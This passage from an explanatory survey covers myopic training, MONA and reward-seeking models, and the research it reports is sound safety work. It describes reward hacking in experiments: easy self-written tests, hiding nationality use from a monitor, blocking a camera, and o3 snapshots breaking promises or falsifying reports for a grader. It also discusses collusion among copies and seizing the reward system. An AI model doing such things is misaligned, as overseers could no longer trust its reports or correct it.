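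A third case concerns an agent that reasons about why it exists. One button gives it +1 reward and ends the environment, and another takes 1 from its reward but gives its predecessor 10. The second button may be the better choice, even though the agent already exists and gets more reward from the first, because the predecessor may be simulating the agent to decide whether to let it exist. If so, the agent improves its chances of existing by pressing the second button. Xu and Hubinger thought that a deployed model might likewise defer to the values of its earlier versions.

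As a remedy, they proposed looking for a "dumb decision theory" that ignores all such considerations. Causal decision theory meets several of the requirements. For instance, it recommends pressing the button because the agent cannot cause its predecessor to do anything. But agents that cooperate with their copies often do better, so an agent that follows causal decision theory has a reason to become one. One commenter was uneasy about relying on people's ability to keep an AI dumb in a few particular ways while it became more capable than them in others.

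None of this affects an agent whose only goal is not to press the button. It refrains every time and is perfectly myopic. Xu and Hubinger noted that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so myopia alone is never enough to show that an agent is safe. For example, a model might have the myopic goal of doing well by the standards of its training process, which would make it perform well in training without making it safe. They thought this unlikely in practice, because such a goal seems more complicated than most tasks developers train for, and they saw no path by which training would gradually lead to it.

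### Reward-seekers

By 2026 researchers were taking a similar goal more seriously. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Such a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Seeking approval as a means amounts to deceptive alignment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly distinguishes between AIs that seek influence through deployment, or something close to it, as an end in itself and schemers, which want what that influence would bring them.

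Models of the first kind could still be dangerous. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, it often takes little to satisfy them, so other misaligned AIs or people trying to take power could easily win them over. Outsiders might even be able to offer them incentives remotely, without infiltrating the project that runs them.

A reward-seeker might also care about more than the current episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a post from March 2026, connects this with what the model regards as itself. If it identifies with its weights, the learned numbers that all its copies share, it may count reward in other episodes as its own. In the button example, such a model would not press the button because it expects that it would be the one to lose reward. It would not need to reason about its predecessors.

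Whether training discourages this depends on what training selects. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that the usual methods reinforce individual actions and so teach reward-seekers to defect against their copies. Pressing the button brings +1 in the same episode, which reinforces pressing, while the −10 comes in another episode and penalizes whatever the agent does there. The result could differ if developers ran many agents side by side and kept the best. Agents that always press average about −9 per episode and agents that always refrain average 0, so the developers would keep those that refrain. The commenter cites work by David Krueger and colleagues on hidden incentives, which includes a test of this kind modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, but was less confident that training would remove the effects of an agent's uncertainty about where it is.

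The March 2026 post likewise predicts that a model that cares about other episodes will lose reward in training when episodes interact, for example by colluding with other agents when it would score better by competing. Training may then change the model's goals, or the model may learn to hide its longer-term goal and act as if it cared only about the current episode. In the second case, it would press the button in training as reliably as a myopic agent.

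## Experiments with myopic optimisation and overseer approval

The debate about myopic training had mostly relied on imagined agents until Farquhar and colleagues tried it on language models. Their method, MONA, reinforces each action only by its immediate reward plus the approval an overseer gives without seeing the results. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward by an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, but MONA is meant to work even when the overseer cannot recognise the hack.

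A theorem in the paper describes what each kind of agent has an incentive to control, meaning what it could control directly to increase its training reward. For an ordinary agent, this includes every state and reward from the current step to the end of the episode. For a MONA agent, it includes only the current step's state, reward and approval, because the training objective leaves out everything later. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a hack in advance, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. The theorem also does not rule out an agent stumbling on the first half of a hack or having goals from another part of its training.

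### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments they designed to make hacking possible. Both methods got the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which another model scored for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote the program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

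Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests. For a list-sorting task, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Such programs earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. Under MONA, passing the tests later did not reinforce writing easy ones. The model earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

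The second environment involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct answer 100% of the time and cash flow predicted it 70%. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

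Over five seeds, the MONA model scored about 0.4 and the ordinary model scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The ordinary model had therefore used hidden information about nationality in its decisions. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect that it tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

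The third environment was a grid on which an agent gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the intended result is one box and one point. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and score twice. The researchers based approval on how well an agent that behaves as intended could do from each position. Agents with a horizon of one step did not block the camera, and blocking became more common as the horizon got longer. The researchers also used MONA to train an agent that always hacked, and it stopped hacking. This suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering a hack.

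*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that neural networks trained on this task had a hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% under MONA. Heath took these figures from the original released data and did not repeat the full training.

The approval in those runs was ideal, so Heath also ran a small pilot in which simple learned models estimated whether an action was part of intended behaviour or of hacking. The best run again showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the pilot is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

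Farquhar and colleagues also tested two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA also did. The researchers suspected problems with the training setup. Even so, the result shows that ordinary training does not always settle on a multi-step strategy that would earn more reward.

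### Approval based on outcomes

In another version of the loan test, hacking came back even though training was still myopic. The researchers had a frozen model, one not updated during training, decide on each rewritten application. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the rewriting. The agent learned to write texts that led the frozen model to use nationality. It could gain by influencing the frozen model, without having to cooperate with its own later step.

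Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how much the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
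| Asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may count gains from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | Can amount to ordinary reinforcement learning |

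The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The third method can fail even if no one intends it to. In the loan test, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the rewriting without knowing why it would succeed.

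### Ngo's objections after the tests

The experiments kept the same imperfect feedback and changed the horizon, so they do not test Ngo's equivalence between approval and reward. Testing it would have required converting the approval scores into matching rewards and training an ordinary agent on those.

The paper also proves that if the approval for an action equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn after it, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the original reward. In the loan test, the optimal policy uses nationality without alerting the monitor, so an overseer who predicted the reward perfectly would have taught the MONA agent to hack. MONA's protection depends on the overseer approving actions because they seem right rather than because they will earn a high reward.

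The loan test with the frozen model supports Ngo's objection to semi-myopia, that manipulation becomes possible again if the overseer waits for results. It also weakens his case for using hindsight, at least when the measured result can be wrong.

Ngo's objection that judging in advance is difficult remains largely untested. In the programming test, the overseer only had to check whether each test case was correct, and in the gridworld, approval came from a calculation. Neither experiment required an overseer to recognise the value of an unfamiliar strategy. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have had great difficulty learning AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant.

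A MONA agent can outperform the expert it learns from. Suppose the approval for each action is the future reward that the expert would earn by taking over afterwards. The agent then does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it takes the action that gives the expert the best prospects. An agent that only imitated the expert could at most match it.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. For example, a model in the programming test could write a program that lists the expected answers to its test cases, or a chatbot could flatter its user. Developers can make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one, but a very capable agent might do serious harm even in a short step.

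The MONA team later compared the method to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People typically rate one response at a time, and the chatbot learns to get a better rating for that response. The team considers this safer than training on the final results of long tasks. Unlike this training, MONA can combine approval with rewards from the environment, such as points for passing tests.

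Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on 2025 systems because those systems could do only limited harm, and recommended better monitoring first. No laboratory appears to have announced since then that it uses MONA. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their team at Google DeepMind now focuses more on "landing things in production", but this does not establish that MONA is in use.

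### Agents that want each action to score well

The experiments measured the agents' behaviour but not their motives. A MONA agent that writes correct test cases may care about correctness, or it may only want a high score for writing them. Alex Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research) calls the second kind of agent a return-on-the-action seeker. Such an agent chooses each action only for its return, which is the discounted sum of rewards that reinforces the action.

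Mallen contrasts it with two other kinds of fitness-seeker. A reward-on-the-episode seeker tries to get high reward for the whole episode. Developers might catch it by honestly offering it control of its own reward in an isolated test, because it would accept if it believed them. A deployment influence seeker tries to be the model used after training, so it would refuse the offer to avoid losing that role.

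Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task, so every action has the same return, and a return-on-the-action seeker behaves exactly like an episode seeker. MONA can separate them by giving each action its own score. Suppose one action scores 6 and allows another 6 on the next step, while a second action scores 4 and allows a 10. An episode seeker prefers the second action because the total is 14 instead of 12. MONA reinforces the first more strongly, so it favours an agent that considers only the score for its present action. Mallen does not think MONA guarantees such an agent, because training could also produce a mixture of other drives that score well.

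Mallen suggests that this agent might be safer than an episode seeker because taking over the world with a single action would be nearly impossible. The agent would have to collude with itself across several actions, as the copies in the button example might, but he does not find the difficulty of this very reassuring. Once the agent controlled the reward system, it could reward its earlier actions while giving up almost nothing, so collusion might require only that it care slightly about the reward for its other actions.

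Mallen also proposes that developers could avoid the loss of performance by setting the approval to zero after training, so that every action's return equals the final reward. The agent would then pursue that reward as effectively as an episode seeker. But it would again have a reason to write easy tests, so the developers would lose much of MONA's protection on those tasks.

A return-on-the-action seeker lacks the myopic cognition that Hubinger wanted. It cares about the score its output receives, not just the output itself, so it could have a reason to deceive the overseer about its present action.

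### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collaborated on the study. A capable model might suspect a test if told what the grader rewards, so the researchers instead trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that presented the claim about the grader as fact.

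The researchers prepared two copies of each model. One learned from documents in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses single quotation marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's, because a model that only aims to help users might otherwise assume that they share the grader's preference.

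The researchers applied this method to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

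| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

The method also gave higher readings for models whose training by Redwood Research had led them to cheat on coding tasks. On short programming problems, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 points to 15.

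The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. It still suggests that reinforcement learning can lead a model to give more weight to its grader's judgement. Replacing rewards with approval would not obviously prevent this, because a MONA agent also does better if it can predict what its overseer will approve of.

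The study by Højmark and colleagues does not measure time horizon. Its tasks were mostly short, and it included no myopically trained model for comparison. A model might break its promise to get a high score for that action, to do well on the whole task, or to gain influence later, and the study's method does not distinguish these motives. To measure horizon, researchers could give models beliefs that make them choose between reward now and reward later, as in Xu and Hubinger's button example.
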